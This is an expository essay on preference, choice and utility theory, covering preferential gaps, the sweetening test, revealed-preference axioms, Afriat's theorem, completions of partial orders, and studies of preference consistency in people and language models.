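# Consistent choice, partial orders and the case for a utility function

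## Basic ideas of preference, choice and utility

Utility theory, a part of decision theory and economics, describes an agent as choosing the option that scores highest on a single numerical scale. The agent may be a person, a company or a machine. An option's score is called its utility. The scores only have to match the agent's ranking of the options and need not measure pleasure or money. Economists use this description to predict behaviour, and philosophers use it to work out what a rational agent would do.

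Suppose an agent prefers pepperoni pizza to plain cheese, mushroom to plain cheese, and a slice with both toppings to a slice with either one alone. It refuses to trade pepperoni for mushroom, and also refuses to trade mushroom for pepperoni. Nothing about this agent is obviously confused, but whether it has a utility function over pizzas depends on what the two refusals mean.

### Preference, indifference and gaps

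The basic notion is weak preference. An agent weakly prefers x to y, written x ≽ y, when it finds x at least as good as y. Since x ≽ y and y ≽ x can each hold or fail, there are four possible cases, each with its own name.

| Is x at least as good as y? | Is y at least as good as x? | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | strict preference for x (x ≻ y) |
| no | yes | strict preference for y (y ≻ x) |
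| yes | yes | indifference (x ∼ y) |
| no | no | preferential gap |

Completeness means that, of any two options, the agent weakly prefers at least one to the other, so the last row never occurs. Transitivity means that if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z. Oyama's microeconomics lecture notes, *Preference and Choice* (2025), call a ranking "rational" when it has both properties. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Theory of Choice* uses the term "preference relation" only for rankings that have both. These naming conventions make completeness easy to overlook, because an economist who adopts them has assumed it before proving anything. People often get by without complete preferences. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* points out, someone who knows that she likes A best out of five objects doesn't need to rank the other four.

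Acyclicity is a weaker condition than transitivity. It rules out only a chain of strict preferences that returns to its starting point, such as A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A. These cycles can arise innocently. The encyclopedia borrows an example from the philosopher George Schumm, in which an agent compares three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. The agent takes the boxes two at a time and notices only one difference in each pair. Box 1 has a nicer red ball than box 2, box 2 has a nicer green ball than box 3, and box 3 has a nicer blue ball than box 1. If the agent goes by these differences, it will prefer 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1.

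An agent's preferences can also be acyclic without being transitive. Suppose a drinker who dislikes sugar is offered a thousand cups of coffee, the first with no sugar and each later cup with one grain more than the last. She cannot taste a difference of one grain, so she is indifferent between neighbouring cups, but she strictly prefers the first cup to the thousandth. Her strict preferences always favour less sugar, so they contain no cycle. Her weak preferences are not transitive, because she weakly prefers each cup to the one before it but does not weakly prefer the thousandth cup to the first.

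A partial order is a transitive ranking that may leave some pairs unranked. Mathematicians call it a "preorder" if it also allows ties between distinct options. The pizza agent's ranking can be drawn as a diamond of four dots, with plain cheese at the bottom, pepperoni on the left, mushroom on the right and the slice with both toppings at the top. Arrows run up from cheese to pepperoni and to mushroom, and from each of those to the top. The agent strictly prefers one slice to another exactly when a path of arrows leads from the second up to the first. Joining two paths end to end gives another path, so these strict preferences are transitive, and no path leads back to where it began. But no path leads from pepperoni to mushroom or from mushroom to pepperoni. If the two refusals express a preferential gap, the agent has a partial order and violates only completeness.

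### A utility function puts a ranking into numbers

Economists once took utility to be a quantity of pleasure. In the early twentieth century Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody had an accurate way to measure such a quantity, and that social scientists should confine themselves to the order in which people rank things. In the modern theory preference comes first, and utility is a way of writing it down. A function u that assigns a real number to every option represents an agent's ranking when, for all x and y,

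x ≽ y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y).

A utility function u assigns a number to each option so that the agent weakly prefers x to y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y). This condition applies to every pair of options, including pairs the agent has never thought about. Preferences with a utility function must be complete, because for any two options either u(x) ≥ u(y) or u(y) ≥ u(x), so the agent weakly prefers at least one to the other. They must also be transitive, because if u(x) ≥ u(y) and u(y) ≥ u(z), then u(x) ≥ u(z). Conversely, every complete and transitive ranking of a finite set of options has a utility function. Infinite sets may need an extra condition.

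Such a function is ordinal, meaning that only the order of its values carries information. If 1, 2 and 3 represent an agent's ranking of three holidays, then so do 1, 2 and 5,000, and so does any strictly increasing transformation of the original numbers. The size of the 5,000 therefore doesn't show how much the agent likes the third holiday. Numbers that measure strength of preference usually come from the agent's choices between gambles, which require further axioms.

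If pepperoni had the higher number in the pizza example, the agent would strictly prefer it, and it would be odd for the agent to refuse to swap mushroom for pepperoni. If mushroom had the higher number, it would be odd to refuse the opposite swap. That leaves equal numbers, which means the agent is indifferent. An indifferent agent could well refuse both swaps, because it gains nothing from either. So the refusals alone don't show whether the agent has a utility function. They are compatible with indifference, which a utility function can represent, and with a gap in the agent's preferences, which it cannot.

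### The sweetening test

To tell the two apart, make one of the options slightly better and see whether that tips the balance.

Suppose an agent can have either of two pots, each containing ten dollar bills, and has no strict preference between them. If a bill is added to the first pot, the agent will prefer that pot, and if a bill is removed from it instead, the agent will prefer the other. The sign that the agent was indifferent between the original pots is that any improvement or worsening of either one, however small, produces a strict preference.

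Now suppose the options are a Fabergé egg (A) and the agent's long-lost wedding album (B), and the agent again has no strict preference between them. If a dollar is added to the egg, the agent prefers the egg with the dollar to the egg alone, but it may still have no strict preference between the egg with the dollar and the album. The usual notation is A+ for a slightly sweetened version of A and A− for a slightly soured one. Such an agent strictly prefers A+ to A but does not strictly prefer A+ to B.

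Suppose an agent strictly prefers A+ to A, has no strict preference between A and B, and does not strictly prefer A+ to B. If its preferences are transitive, it cannot be indifferent between A and B. Indifference would imply A ≽ B, and since A+ ≽ A, transitivity would give A+ ≽ B. If B ≽ A+ also held, then A ≽ B would give A ≽ A+, which contradicts the strict preference for A+ over A. An agent indifferent between A and B would therefore strictly prefer A+ to B. This agent does not, so it has a preferential gap between A and B, meaning that it weakly prefers neither to the other.

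The test relies on transitivity. Suppose the coffee drinker can taste a difference only when it exceeds 600 grains. She is indifferent between the cup with 999 grains and the cup with 500. Removing all the sugar from the first cup is an improvement she would notice and welcome, but she would still be indifferent between the sugarless cup and the cup with 500. She therefore fails the test even though her preferences have no gaps. A failed test points either to a gap or to a breakdown of transitivity, and other comparisons are needed to tell which.

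The test can also rule out a transitive tie with one sweetening that leaves the agent undecided, but no finite number of sweetenings that produce a preference can prove a tie, because a smaller improvement might have made no difference. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a book-length defence of the axioms of expected utility, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson considers whether a gap could be so delicate that every sweetening and souring would break it. He notes that relabelling all of a perfectly orthodox agent's ties as gaps need not change its behaviour. To give the distinction practical content, he stipulates that a gap survives at least some sourings, and he treats any supposed gap that does not as indifference. This seems right, or at least harmless, since a gap that affects no choice would be of little interest.

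Suppose the pizza agent wants pennies. We can offer it a mushroom slice and a penny for its pepperoni slice, and make the reverse offer when it holds mushroom. If it accepts both offers, its earlier refusals to trade look like the inertia of an indifferent agent. If it still keeps whichever slice it holds, and its preferences are transitive, it has a preferential gap and therefore no utility function over pizzas.

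An agent's behaviour can reveal gaps in its preferences, even though it always ends up with one of the two options it faces. A single choice is weak evidence of preference, since an agent may pick the egg because it prefers the egg or because it had to pick something. We can tell these cases apart by observing the pattern of its choices when somebody adds or removes a dollar. This works even if we define preference in terms of choice, with no reference to mental states, as the economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938, though most of his colleagues did not go that far.

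Philosophers call this reasoning the Small Improvement Argument, a name due to Ruth Chang, and usually apply it to what is better rather than to what somebody prefers. In Joseph Raz's example, a person could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but they do not seem equally good either, because a slightly improved legal career would still not seem better than the musical one. The version about preferences is older. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces it to hints in Leonard Savage's 1954 work and to a 1958 paper by R. Duncan Luce, who credited Howard Raiffa. The two versions can give different results, since someone might think the careers incomparable in value and still, as a matter of taste, rank every legal career above every musical one.

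Not everyone accepts that such cases reveal a real gap. On one view, the person choosing between being a lawyer and a clarinettist has a complete ranking, which more knowledge or reflection would uncover. On another, defended by John Broome, the trouble is vagueness. Just as a man can be a borderline case of baldness, it can be indeterminate which of two careers is better, and then it is not false that the first is better, that the second is better, or that they are equal. Chang herself holds that the careers may be "on a par", a fourth relation distinct from better, worse and equal. Parity is compatible with a preferential gap, which is defined as two answers of "no" and so excludes only the three standard relations. The other two views are harder to reconcile with a gap. If the agent does not know its own ranking, the apparent gap is a question it has not yet answered, and if its preferences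 are vague, "no" may be the wrong answer to both questions. The sweetening test cannot distinguish these views, because on all of them adding a dollar to one option would not settle the choice.

### Three claims about maximising utility

A menu is the set of options available to an agent on some occasion. A choice function specifies which options the agent may choose from each menu. A course of action is a dominated strategy if the agent strictly prefers the result of another course that was available to it. A money pump is a foreseeable series of choices in which an agent's preferences lead or allow it to follow a dominated strategy.

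We can now separate three claims that people often confuse. The first is that we can describe an agent as maximising utility. This is a mathematical claim. If the agent's ranking has the right properties, a suitable function exists, and the agent behaves as if it were consulting that function, whether or not its decisions involve anything like a number.

A different claim is that rationality requires an agent to be describable in this way. Gustafsson defends a version of it by arguing that an otherwise rational agent who violates some axiom would, in some possible situation, pay for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance every choice it would face. He says the situation need not be likely, and that an agent's rationality should not depend on the circumstances it happens to be in. He does not try to show that acyclic preferences are useful or that cyclic ones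 tend to turn out badly.

The remaining claim is a prediction that sufficiently capable agents will in fact be describable as utility maximisers. Writers on artificial intelligence have been especially drawn to it. *Coherence theorems*, a page on Arbital, an online reference work popular in that field, sketches the kind of theorem that would support it, namely that an agent whose behaviour fits no consistent overall ordering must be following dominated strategies. The prediction also requires that capable agents avoid dominated strategies or soon stop following them. Gustafsson's argument cannot establish this empirical premise, since an agent loses nothing to a money pump that nobody builds. Many successful companies are run by boards that decide by majority vote, and such boards can have cyclic preferences even when every member's ranking is complete and transitive.

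Researchers have begun to look for coherent rankings in language models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to the pairwise choices of seven models in four domains (religions, animals, countries and policies), then used them to predict choices left out of the fitting. The predictions were right 94% of the time on average, and at least about 89% of the time for every model in every domain. The models' behaviour in later experiments matched these utilities less closely.

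A model's choices can be highly consistent on average and still depart systematically from a single ranking. Suppose a model picks i over j 70% of the time and j over k 80% of the time. If its choices reflect one fixed ranking plus standard random noise, it should pick i over k at least 80% of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found significant violations of this condition in every model and dataset it examined, which no single ranking with standard noise could explain.

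Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, came closer to the sweetening test. They took statements describing outcomes and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each, making seven versions in all. Models then chose between each version and 30 fixed comparison statements, 20 times per pair. If a model is coherent, the share of choices going to the statement should never fall as the statement improves. GPT-5.4 met that standard in 41% of cases with reasoning off and 59% with it on, while the smaller GPT-5.4-Mini did better, at 54% and 74%. The standard is strict, because one small dip across the seven versions counts as a failure. Ajayi and colleagues read the failures as intransitivity. Some could instead come from gaps in a model's preferences, because a model that picks arbitrarily between options it does not rank would also produce dips, without going against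 any strict preference.

All this evidence comes from forced choices between two statements. If a model must pick one, its answers cannot show that it is unable to rank them, so even a utility function that fit those answers perfectly would not show whether the model's preferences are complete.

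## When consistent choices yield a utility function

Suppose an agent scores holidays from 1 to 3 on comfort, weather and food. Holiday X scores (1, 2, 3), Y scores (2, 3, 1) and Z scores (3, 1, 2). The agent prefers whichever of two holidays scores higher on more criteria. It prefers Y to X for the comfort and the weather, X to Z for the weather and the food, and Z to Y for the comfort and the food.

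This agent has an answer for every pair and would give the same answer tomorrow, so it has no preferential gaps. But its preferences form a cycle, Y ≻ X ≻ Z ≻ Y, and a utility function would have to satisfy u(Y) > u(X) > u(Z) > u(Y), which is impossible. If three voters replace the three criteria, the agent's rule becomes majority voting, and the same cycle appears. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* explains that the economist Kenneth Arrow excluded such cycles by assumption in his theory of voting, requiring that combining the voters' rankings always yield an ordering.

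Always making the same choice from each pair of options is therefore not enough for a utility function. When all three holidays are on the menu, the holiday agent prefers one of the others to whichever one it takes. The classical theorems exclude such cycles with conditions that link an agent's choices from different menus.

### The weak axiom and Sen's two conditions

If someone takes x when she could have had y, we can reasonably infer that she finds x at least as good as y. This is Paul Samuelson's principle of revealed preference. Because a choice function may permit several options from one menu, the revealed preference can be weak or strict. If the agent may choose x from a menu that contains y, she reveals that she finds x at least as good as y. If she may choose x but not y from that menu, she reveals a strict preference for x.

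Samuelson's consistency condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference, has several versions. Border (2012) counts four in *Introductory Notes on Preference and Rational Choice* and adopts the one he thinks most common. In this version, if an agent may choose x from some menu containing y, then whenever it may choose y from a menu containing x, it may also choose x.

The holiday agent violates the weak axiom when it chooses from all three holidays. If it chooses Y, it does so with Z available, yet it chooses Z from the menu {Y, Z}. Choosing X or Z leads to the same kind of conflict.

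The economist Amartya Sen split the axiom into two conditions, each comparing choices from a menu with choices from a smaller menu inside it. Let c(B) be the set of options the agent may choose from menu B, and let A be a menu contained in B.

- Alpha: if x is in A and in c(B), then x is in c(A).
- Beta: if x and y are both in c(A), and y is in c(B), then x is in c(B).

Choosing the tallest player in a sports league illustrates both alpha and beta. If the tallest player in the league plays for Leeds, she is also the tallest player at Leeds, as alpha requires. If two players tie as the tallest at Leeds and one of them is the tallest in the league, then so is the other, as beta requires.

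If the overlap of any two menus is itself a menu, alpha and beta together are equivalent to the weak axiom. To see why they imply it, suppose menus A and B both contain x and y, and the agent may choose x from A and y from B. By alpha, it may choose either from the overlap of A and B. Since it may choose y from B, beta implies that it may also choose x from B, as the weak axiom requires.

Luce and Raiffa described a diner who violates alpha. He orders chicken when the only alternative is steak tartare, but he orders the tartare once he learns that the restaurant also serves frogs' legs. His behaviour is sensible if frogs' legs are a sign of a good kitchen. Such cases later led Sen to doubt that anyone can judge consistency from choices alone.

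Beta is more directly relevant to gaps. The agent described earlier has no strict preference between a Fabergé egg and a wedding album, even after somebody adds a dollar to the egg. If offered the album and the egg, with or without the dollar, it may choose either. If offered the album, the plain egg and the egg with a dollar, it may choose anything but the plain egg, because it always prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone. These choices satisfy alpha but violate beta, because the plain egg and the album are both acceptable when they are the only options, but only the album remains acceptable when the egg with a dollar is added.

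Suppose an agent picks freely among its maximal options, meaning those to which it strictly prefers nothing else on the menu. Its choices will violate beta whenever it has a gap of this kind. Requiring beta for consistency therefore rules out the most natural way of choosing with gaps, though weaker axioms permit it.

### From choices to a complete ranking

Arrow showed in 1959 that the theory becomes much simpler if the agent has a choice from every finite menu. Sen showed in 1971 that having a choice from every menu of two or three options is enough. In their result, the menus include all of these, and the agent chooses at least one option from every menu. Such an agent satisfies the weak axiom if and only if it has a complete, transitive ranking and the options it may choose from each menu are exactly those it ranks highest.

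To begin the proof, let x ≽ y mean that the agent may choose x from the menu {x, y}.

This ranking is complete because the agent chooses something from every pair, so either x ≽ y or y ≽ x.

To show that ≽ is transitive, suppose x ≽ y and y ≽ z, and consider the menu {x, y, z}. If the agent may choose z from it, then by the weak axiom it may also choose y, because it may choose y from {y, z}. If it may choose y, then by the same reasoning it may choose x. Since it may choose something, it may choose x. Now consider {x, z}. If the agent refused x there, it would choose z and reject x. The weak axiom forbids this because the agent may choose x from {x, y, z}, which also contains z. So x ≽ z.

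The remaining step is to show that the agent may choose exactly the top-ranked options from larger menus too. If it may choose x from a menu that contains y, the argument just given for {x, z} shows that x ≽ y, so any option it may choose is ranked at least as high as everything else on the menu. Conversely, suppose x ≽ y for every y on the menu. The agent may choose at least one option y from the menu, and the weak axiom then implies that it may choose x as well.

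If the set of options is finite, a utility function follows directly, though it may be a strange one. Border imagines somebody with a great fear of odd numbers, who prefers $2 to $1,001 and $1,001 to $1. This person takes $1,001 when the only alternative is $1, but $2 when all three amounts are available. Most people would call these choices irrational, but they satisfy the weak axiom.

### The premise of a choice from every menu

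The proof of completeness used only the premise that the agent chooses something from every pair, not the weak axiom. Schenone (2023) observes in *Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference* that revealed weak preference is always complete because the agent always chooses something. So completeness in the theorem comes from assuming that the agent will always choose and treating each choice as a ranking, not from consistency.

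Whether this description is fair depends on why the agent chose. Border describes a person who must pick between a holiday in Cork and one in Ayr and has no feelings that relate the two. He distinguishes this from indifference, which he regards as a felt relation. If the person tosses a coin, Cork and Ayr still count as tied under the definition of x ≽ y.

Under the definition, the egg and the album also count as tied, as do the sweetened egg and the album. By the reasoning behind the sweetening test, a transitive ranking cannot contain both ties, so a gap looks like a failure of transitivity in this kind of choice data. The gap may not show up at all if the agent settles such cases by a fixed policy. Suppose it always takes the album when it can, perhaps because it was told to. Its choices then satisfy the weak axiom and fit a complete ranking with the album on top, even if the agent has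 no preference between the album and either egg.

Schenone replaces the weak axiom with two conditions. One makes the ranking revealed by pairs transitive, and the other makes choices from larger menus follow that ranking. Either can hold without the other. In one of his examples, a shopper offered two fruits at a time chooses apples over bananas, kiwis and dates, is willing to take either bananas or kiwis, and chooses both over dates. This ranking is complete and transitive, with dates at the bottom. But from all four fruits the shopper may choose apples or dates, so this choice does not follow the ranking. The egg agent's choice from three options does follow from its choices on pairs, but the relation revealed by those pairs is not transitive.

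The premise also requires a lot of data. With 20 options there are 1,330 menus of two or three, and more than a million menus in total. Leaving some menus out can make the axiom useless. If an observer sees the holiday agent choose only from the three pairs, the weak axiom holds trivially, because no two holidays appear together on more than one menu. *Choice, Preferences and Utility* (Dean 2015) uses a cycle of this kind to show that alpha and beta also hold trivially on such data. *On the Necessity of Pairs and Triplets* (He 2012) shows that other collections of menus can work for many of the classic axioms, but they must have suitable properties.

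Arrow defended the broad premise as a simplification. Sen asked why anyone would expect the axioms to hold only for the menus that shoppers happen to face. Bossert, Sprumont and Suzumura (2002), in *Consistent Rationalizability*, reply that a domain containing every finite menu may well be unsuitable for many applications. I think most economists would agree that whether the premise is suitable depends on the purpose.

 

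People designing a voting procedure or asking what rationality requires can reasonably consider choices that nobody will ever face. Testing whether a particular shopper maximises utility requires a different theorem, because the only data are a few purchases.

### From a ranking to numbers

A complete and transitive ranking of infinitely many options may have no utility function, but one always exists if the options are countable, meaning that we can arrange them in a list. We can construct it by going through the list and assigning numbers one at a time. If an option ties with an earlier one, it gets the same number. Otherwise, it gets a number that fits its place among the earlier options, which is always possible because there is another real number between any two.

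When quantities vary continuously, consistent preferences may not have a utility function. Suppose an agent choosing between bundles of wine and bread always prefers the one with more wine, and if the amounts of wine are equal, the one with more bread. This is called a lexicographic order because dictionaries order words the same way, by the first letter and then by the second. It is complete and transitive, but no real-valued function represents it.

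To prove this, suppose there were such a function u. For each amount of wine w, the agent prefers w with a loaf to w without one, so u(w, 1) > u(w, 0), and an interval lies between these two numbers. If w is more than w′, then u(w, 0) > u(w′, 1), so the intervals for different amounts of wine do not overlap. Each interval contains a rational number (a ratio of two whole numbers), so each amount of wine would have its own rational number. But there are as many amounts of wine as there are real numbers, and Georg Cantor proved that there are too many real numbers to give each one a different rational number.

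Varma (1989) complained in *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist* that finance textbooks had overlooked the problem. Eugene Fama and Merton Miller, for example, claimed in their textbook that completeness and transitivity were sufficient for a utility function over bundles of goods.

The economist Gérard Debreu supplied the missing condition, continuity. A ranking is continuous if, whenever the agent strictly prefers x to y, it also strictly prefers any bundle close enough to x over any bundle close enough to y. Debreu's theorem implies that every complete, transitive and continuous ranking of bundles of goods has a continuous utility function. The wine drinker's ranking is not continuous, because the agent prefers a litre of wine and a loaf to a litre of wine alone, but removing any wine from the first bundle, however little, reverses the preference.

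Continuity is sufficient but not necessary for a utility function to exist. Dean's necessary and sufficient condition is that there is a countable set of benchmark options such that, whenever x ≻ y, some benchmark z satisfies x ≽ z ≽ y. The wine drinker's preferences fail this condition because they would need at least one benchmark for every amount of wine, and there are uncountably many amounts.

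This exception matters more for the mathematics than for behaviour. The wine drinker's ranking has no cycles or gaps, and two numbers compared in order can describe it. If the wine drinker goes shopping with a fixed sum of money, it spends everything on wine, just as it would if its utility were the amount of wine. Nobody could tell from its purchases that its ranking has no utility function.

### Testing a record of purchases

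A shopping record usually contains one purchase at each set of prices, with no sign of what else the shopper would have accepted. Indifference among all bundles would therefore explain any record. Economists rule this out by assuming that near every bundle there is another that the shopper strictly prefers. Suppose she buys x when y would have cost less. Some bundle close to y is better than y and still affordable, and she bought x instead, so she must strictly prefer x to y. If y would have cost the same as x, we can infer only that she finds x at least as good.

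The weak axiom compares only two purchases at a time, so it can miss a longer cycle. For example, a shopper might buy one item on each of three days and always pick the one with the middle price.

| Day | Price of wine | Price of bread | Price of cheese | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | wine |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | bread |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | cheese |

On day 1 she bought wine although bread was cheaper, so she revealed a strict preference for wine over bread. Likewise, she revealed a strict preference for bread over cheese on day 2 and for cheese over wine on day 3. Her purchases satisfy the weak axiom because no two days conflict. When she bought bread, for instance, wine cost more than she spent. But her revealed preferences form the same kind of cycle as the three holidays.

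The generalised axiom of revealed preference excludes cycles of every length. Suppose a chain of purchases leads from x to y, each revealing that one bundle is at least as good as the next. The axiom then requires that the shopper never bought y when x would have cost less.

In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that this condition is exactly what a utility function requires. Let the shopper buy bundle xᵢ at prices pᵢ, and write pᵢ·x for the cost of bundle x at those prices. For any finite record, Afriat's theorem implies that the following are equivalent:

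- The purchases satisfy the generalised axiom.
- There are numbers uᵢ and positive numbers λᵢ such that uᵢ ≤ uⱼ + λⱼ pⱼ·(xᵢ − xⱼ) for every pair of purchases i and j.
- The purchases maximise some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function.

Here uᵢ is the utility of the i-th bundle and λᵢ is the extra utility from one more unit of money at the i-th purchase. Given such numbers, we can define the utility of any bundle x as the smallest value of uⱼ + λⱼ pⱼ·(x − xⱼ) across all purchases j. The inequalities guarantee that this function gives xᵢ the value uᵢ. Any bundle that cost no more than xᵢ at prices pᵢ gets at most uᵢ, so the shopper could not have done better. The harder part of the proof, which Dean omits as cumbersome, shows that the numbers exist whenever the generalised axiom holds.

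Afriat's theorem needs no premise about choices from every menu, but it doesn't show that the shopper ranks every pair of bundles. Her purchases reveal a ranking of only some pairs, and the theorem shows that this ranking has a completion, meaning a complete, transitive ranking that keeps all the revealed preferences. Usually it has many completions, which disagree about bundles she has never bought. An economist who picks one of them may be attributing preferences to the shopper that she doesn't have.

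### Measuring departures from consistency

Real purchase records often fail the test, so economists also measure how badly they fail. Suppose a shopper buys one unit of the first good and two of the second, written (1, 2), at prices of 1 and 2. She spends 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5, but the bundle (2, 1) would have cost only 4. Later, at prices of 2 and 1, she buys (2, 1) and again spends 5, but (1, 2) would have cost only 4. Each purchase reveals a strict preference for the bundle she bought over the other, so together they violate the weak axiom and hence the generalised axiom.

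To compute Afriat's critical cost-efficiency index, we shrink every budget by the same proportion until the violations disappear. If we keep a fraction e of each budget, the shopper has 5e to spend on each occasion. When e is greater than 0.8, the bundle she did not buy still costs less than the reduced budget, so the violation remains. At e = 0.8, that bundle costs exactly the reduced budget of 4, so neither purchase reveals a strict preference and the violation disappears. Her index is therefore 0.8, which means her inconsistency may have wasted up to 20% of her budget. A perfectly consistent shopper scores 1.

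Federico Echenique and colleagues proposed another index, the money pump index, which is the share of a shopper's spending that a trader could extract by exploiting a cycle. It is also 20% in this example, since the shopper overspends by 1 on each occasion out of a total of 10. Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, calculates that 25 purchases allow more than a trillion possible cycles of length ten, so he estimates the average index across cycles from random samples. He applied the method to 396 households whose supermarket purchases violated the generalised axiom.

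### How consistent people are

*Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment that Ahn and colleagues had published in 2014. Each of 154 subjects divided 50 budgets, one at a time, among three accounts. Only one account would pay out, returning one token for every token in it. Subjects knew that one of the accounts had a one-in-three chance of paying, but not how the remaining two-thirds was split between the other two. Token prices varied widely from round to round, which gave subjects many opportunities to contradict themselves.

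Only 20 of the 154 subjects (13%) were perfectly consistent. The median subject had 4 violations of the weak axiom and 10 cycles that violated the generalised axiom. The violations were mostly small as measured by the efficiency index, which was about 0.96 for the median subject and below 0.86 for only about one subject in ten. Counting cycles gives a very different impression, because a few subjects had millions of them.

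The results don't seem to depend on the probabilities being unknown. In a companion experiment, *Ever Since Allais* (2025), the same four economists told 168 subjects that all three accounts were equally likely to pay. Of these subjects, 16.1% were perfectly consistent, and 63.1% had an index above 0.95.

Much of this consistency was compatible with poor decisions. If all the accounts are equally likely to pay, putting more tokens in a more expensive account than in a cheaper one is a mistake, because swapping the two amounts would give the same chances for less money. A utility function can still fit such choices if it favours tokens in the expensive account. When the researchers considered only utility functions that always favour better chances of higher payoffs, the share of subjects scoring above 0.95 fell from 63.1% to 28.0%.

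With three accounts, the experiments could also separate violations of the weak axiom from longer cycles, whereas with only two goods every violation of the generalised axiom includes a violation of the weak axiom. In both experiments, every subject who violated the generalised axiom also violated the weak axiom. Nobody behaved like the shopper who always buys the item with the middle price, whose purchases conflict only when all three are compared.

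Dembo and colleagues take the violations of the weak axiom as evidence of incomplete preferences. They reason that a subject who maximised a complete preference, even an intransitive one, would satisfy the axiom. This inference holds only if the subject made no mistakes and her preferences stayed the same for all 50 rounds. The efficiency index, however, is usually understood as a measure of mistakes. A violation of the weak axiom could result from incomplete preferences or from a mistake, and we can't determine which from the test alone.

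Gaps can also explain too much. Imagine a subject who strictly prefers one bundle to another only when it has more tokens in some account and no fewer in any other, and who has gaps between all other pairs. Every bundle that uses up the budget is a maximal option for her, because any bundle she strictly prefers to it would cost more than she has. The experiment required subjects to spend their whole budget, so she could have produced any of the 154 records, including the 20 perfect ones.

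A perfect score does not rule out gaps either. One subject in the experiment spent about the same amount on each account in every round, and her index rounded to 1.000. Her choices fit a logarithmic utility function, but anyone can split a budget into three equal parts without comparing the bundles. The experiment had no sweetening test and did not let her decline to choose, so it could not show whether she had gaps.

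## Representing a ranking that leaves some pairs unranked

An agent with a preferential gap has no utility function, because a utility function ranks every pair. We can still describe its preferences with numbers, either by using a single function and accepting that it will rank pairs the agent doesn't, or by using several functions and treating a pair as unranked when they order it differently.

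### One number for each option

Suppose an agent faces finitely many options, its strict preferences are acyclic, and it is not indifferent between any two of them. Then some option has nothing ranked below it. Otherwise we could keep moving from each option to a worse one and eventually return to one we had already visited, forming a cycle. We give this bottom option the number 1 and set it aside, give the number 2 to a bottom option among the rest, and continue until every option has a number. If the agent strictly prefers x to y, then x cannot be at the bottom until y has been set aside, so x gets the higher number.

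For the pizza agent, plain cheese comes first and the slice with both toppings comes last. Pepperoni and mushroom go in between, and we can put them in either order or give them the same number.

| Function | Cheese | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Both | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | mushroom over pepperoni |
| g | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | pepperoni over mushroom |
| h | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | a tie |

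All three are one-way utility functions, which economists call Richter–Peleg functions. Such a function gives the higher number to whichever of two options the agent strictly prefers, and equal numbers to options between which it is indifferent. The agent's preferences constrain the numbers, but we cannot work back from the numbers to the preferences. Gorno and Monteiro (2025) point out in *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences* that we cannot tell from equal numbers whether the agent is indifferent or has a gap. We also cannot infer a strict preference from unequal numbers, since mushroom's 3 and pepperoni's 2 could just reflect the order in which we happened to set the slices aside.

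One such function is enough to find an acceptable choice. The highest-scoring option on a menu is maximal, because any option the agent strictly preferred to it would score higher.

### Filling every gap

Ranking the slices by f, g or h gives a completion of the agent's preferences. In 1930 Edward Szpilrajn proved that every partial order, even one over infinitely many options, has a completion.

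The proof fills one gap at a time. If a transitive ranking leaves x and y unranked, we put x above y, and put everything at least as good as x above everything that y is at least as good as. These additions cannot conflict with the agent's existing preferences. If we had put a above b when the agent already found b at least as good as a, then y ≽ b ≽ a ≽ x, and transitivity would give y ≽ x, but x and y were unranked. The new ranking is still transitive, so we can repeat the step until no gaps are left. For infinite sets the proof relies on the axiom of choice, so it shows that a completion exists without giving a way to construct one.

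We could equally well have put y above x. So for every pair the agent leaves unranked, some completions put one option higher and some put the other higher, and the only comparisons common to all completions are the agent's own.

Ties need more care. The coffee drinker who cannot taste a single grain of sugar has acyclic strict preferences, but she has no one-way utility function. Neighbouring cups would need equal numbers, so all thousand cups would, yet the first must score higher than the last. (If we dropped the requirement about ties, we could score each cup by how little sugar it contains, but the scores would then separate cups she regards as equally good.)

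In 1976 the economist Kotaro Suzumura proved that a ranking has a completion if and only if no cycle of weak preferences contains a strict one. Her ranking violates this condition because a chain of weak preferences leads from the thousandth cup to the first, one cup at a time, and she strictly prefers the first to the thousandth.

The condition is necessary because a completion keeps every existing preference. If x ≻ y and a chain of weak preferences leads from y back to x, transitivity gives y ≽ x, which contradicts the strict preference. The condition is also sufficient because, if there is no such cycle, we can add all the comparisons that transitivity requires without turning any strict preference into a tie, and then fill the remaining gaps as before.

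Suzumura's condition is weaker than transitivity and stronger than acyclicity. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, argues that rationality requires no more than this of an agent with incomplete preferences, because transitivity can commit the agent to comparisons it has no basis for making. His example is a teacher who knows her students' marks only within a range.

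| Student | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

The teacher sees a difference in a subject only when two ranges do not overlap. She ranks Ann above Bob, who is clearly worse at maths and not clearly better at English. She ranks Bob and Carol equally, because each is clearly better at one subject. She leaves Ann and Carol unranked, because their ranges overlap in both subjects. Transitivity would require her to rank Ann above Carol. Suzumura's condition allows her to leave them unranked, but any completion of her ranking must put Ann above Carol.

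The teacher's ranking would still be intransitive and still satisfy Suzumura's condition if she swapped her labels, treating Ann and Carol as tied and Bob and Carol as unranked. One could argue that she should, since Ann and Carol look more like a tie than Bob and Carol do. The condition allows intransitivity only where pairs are unranked, and for a complete ranking it is equivalent to transitivity.

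### Completions without numbers

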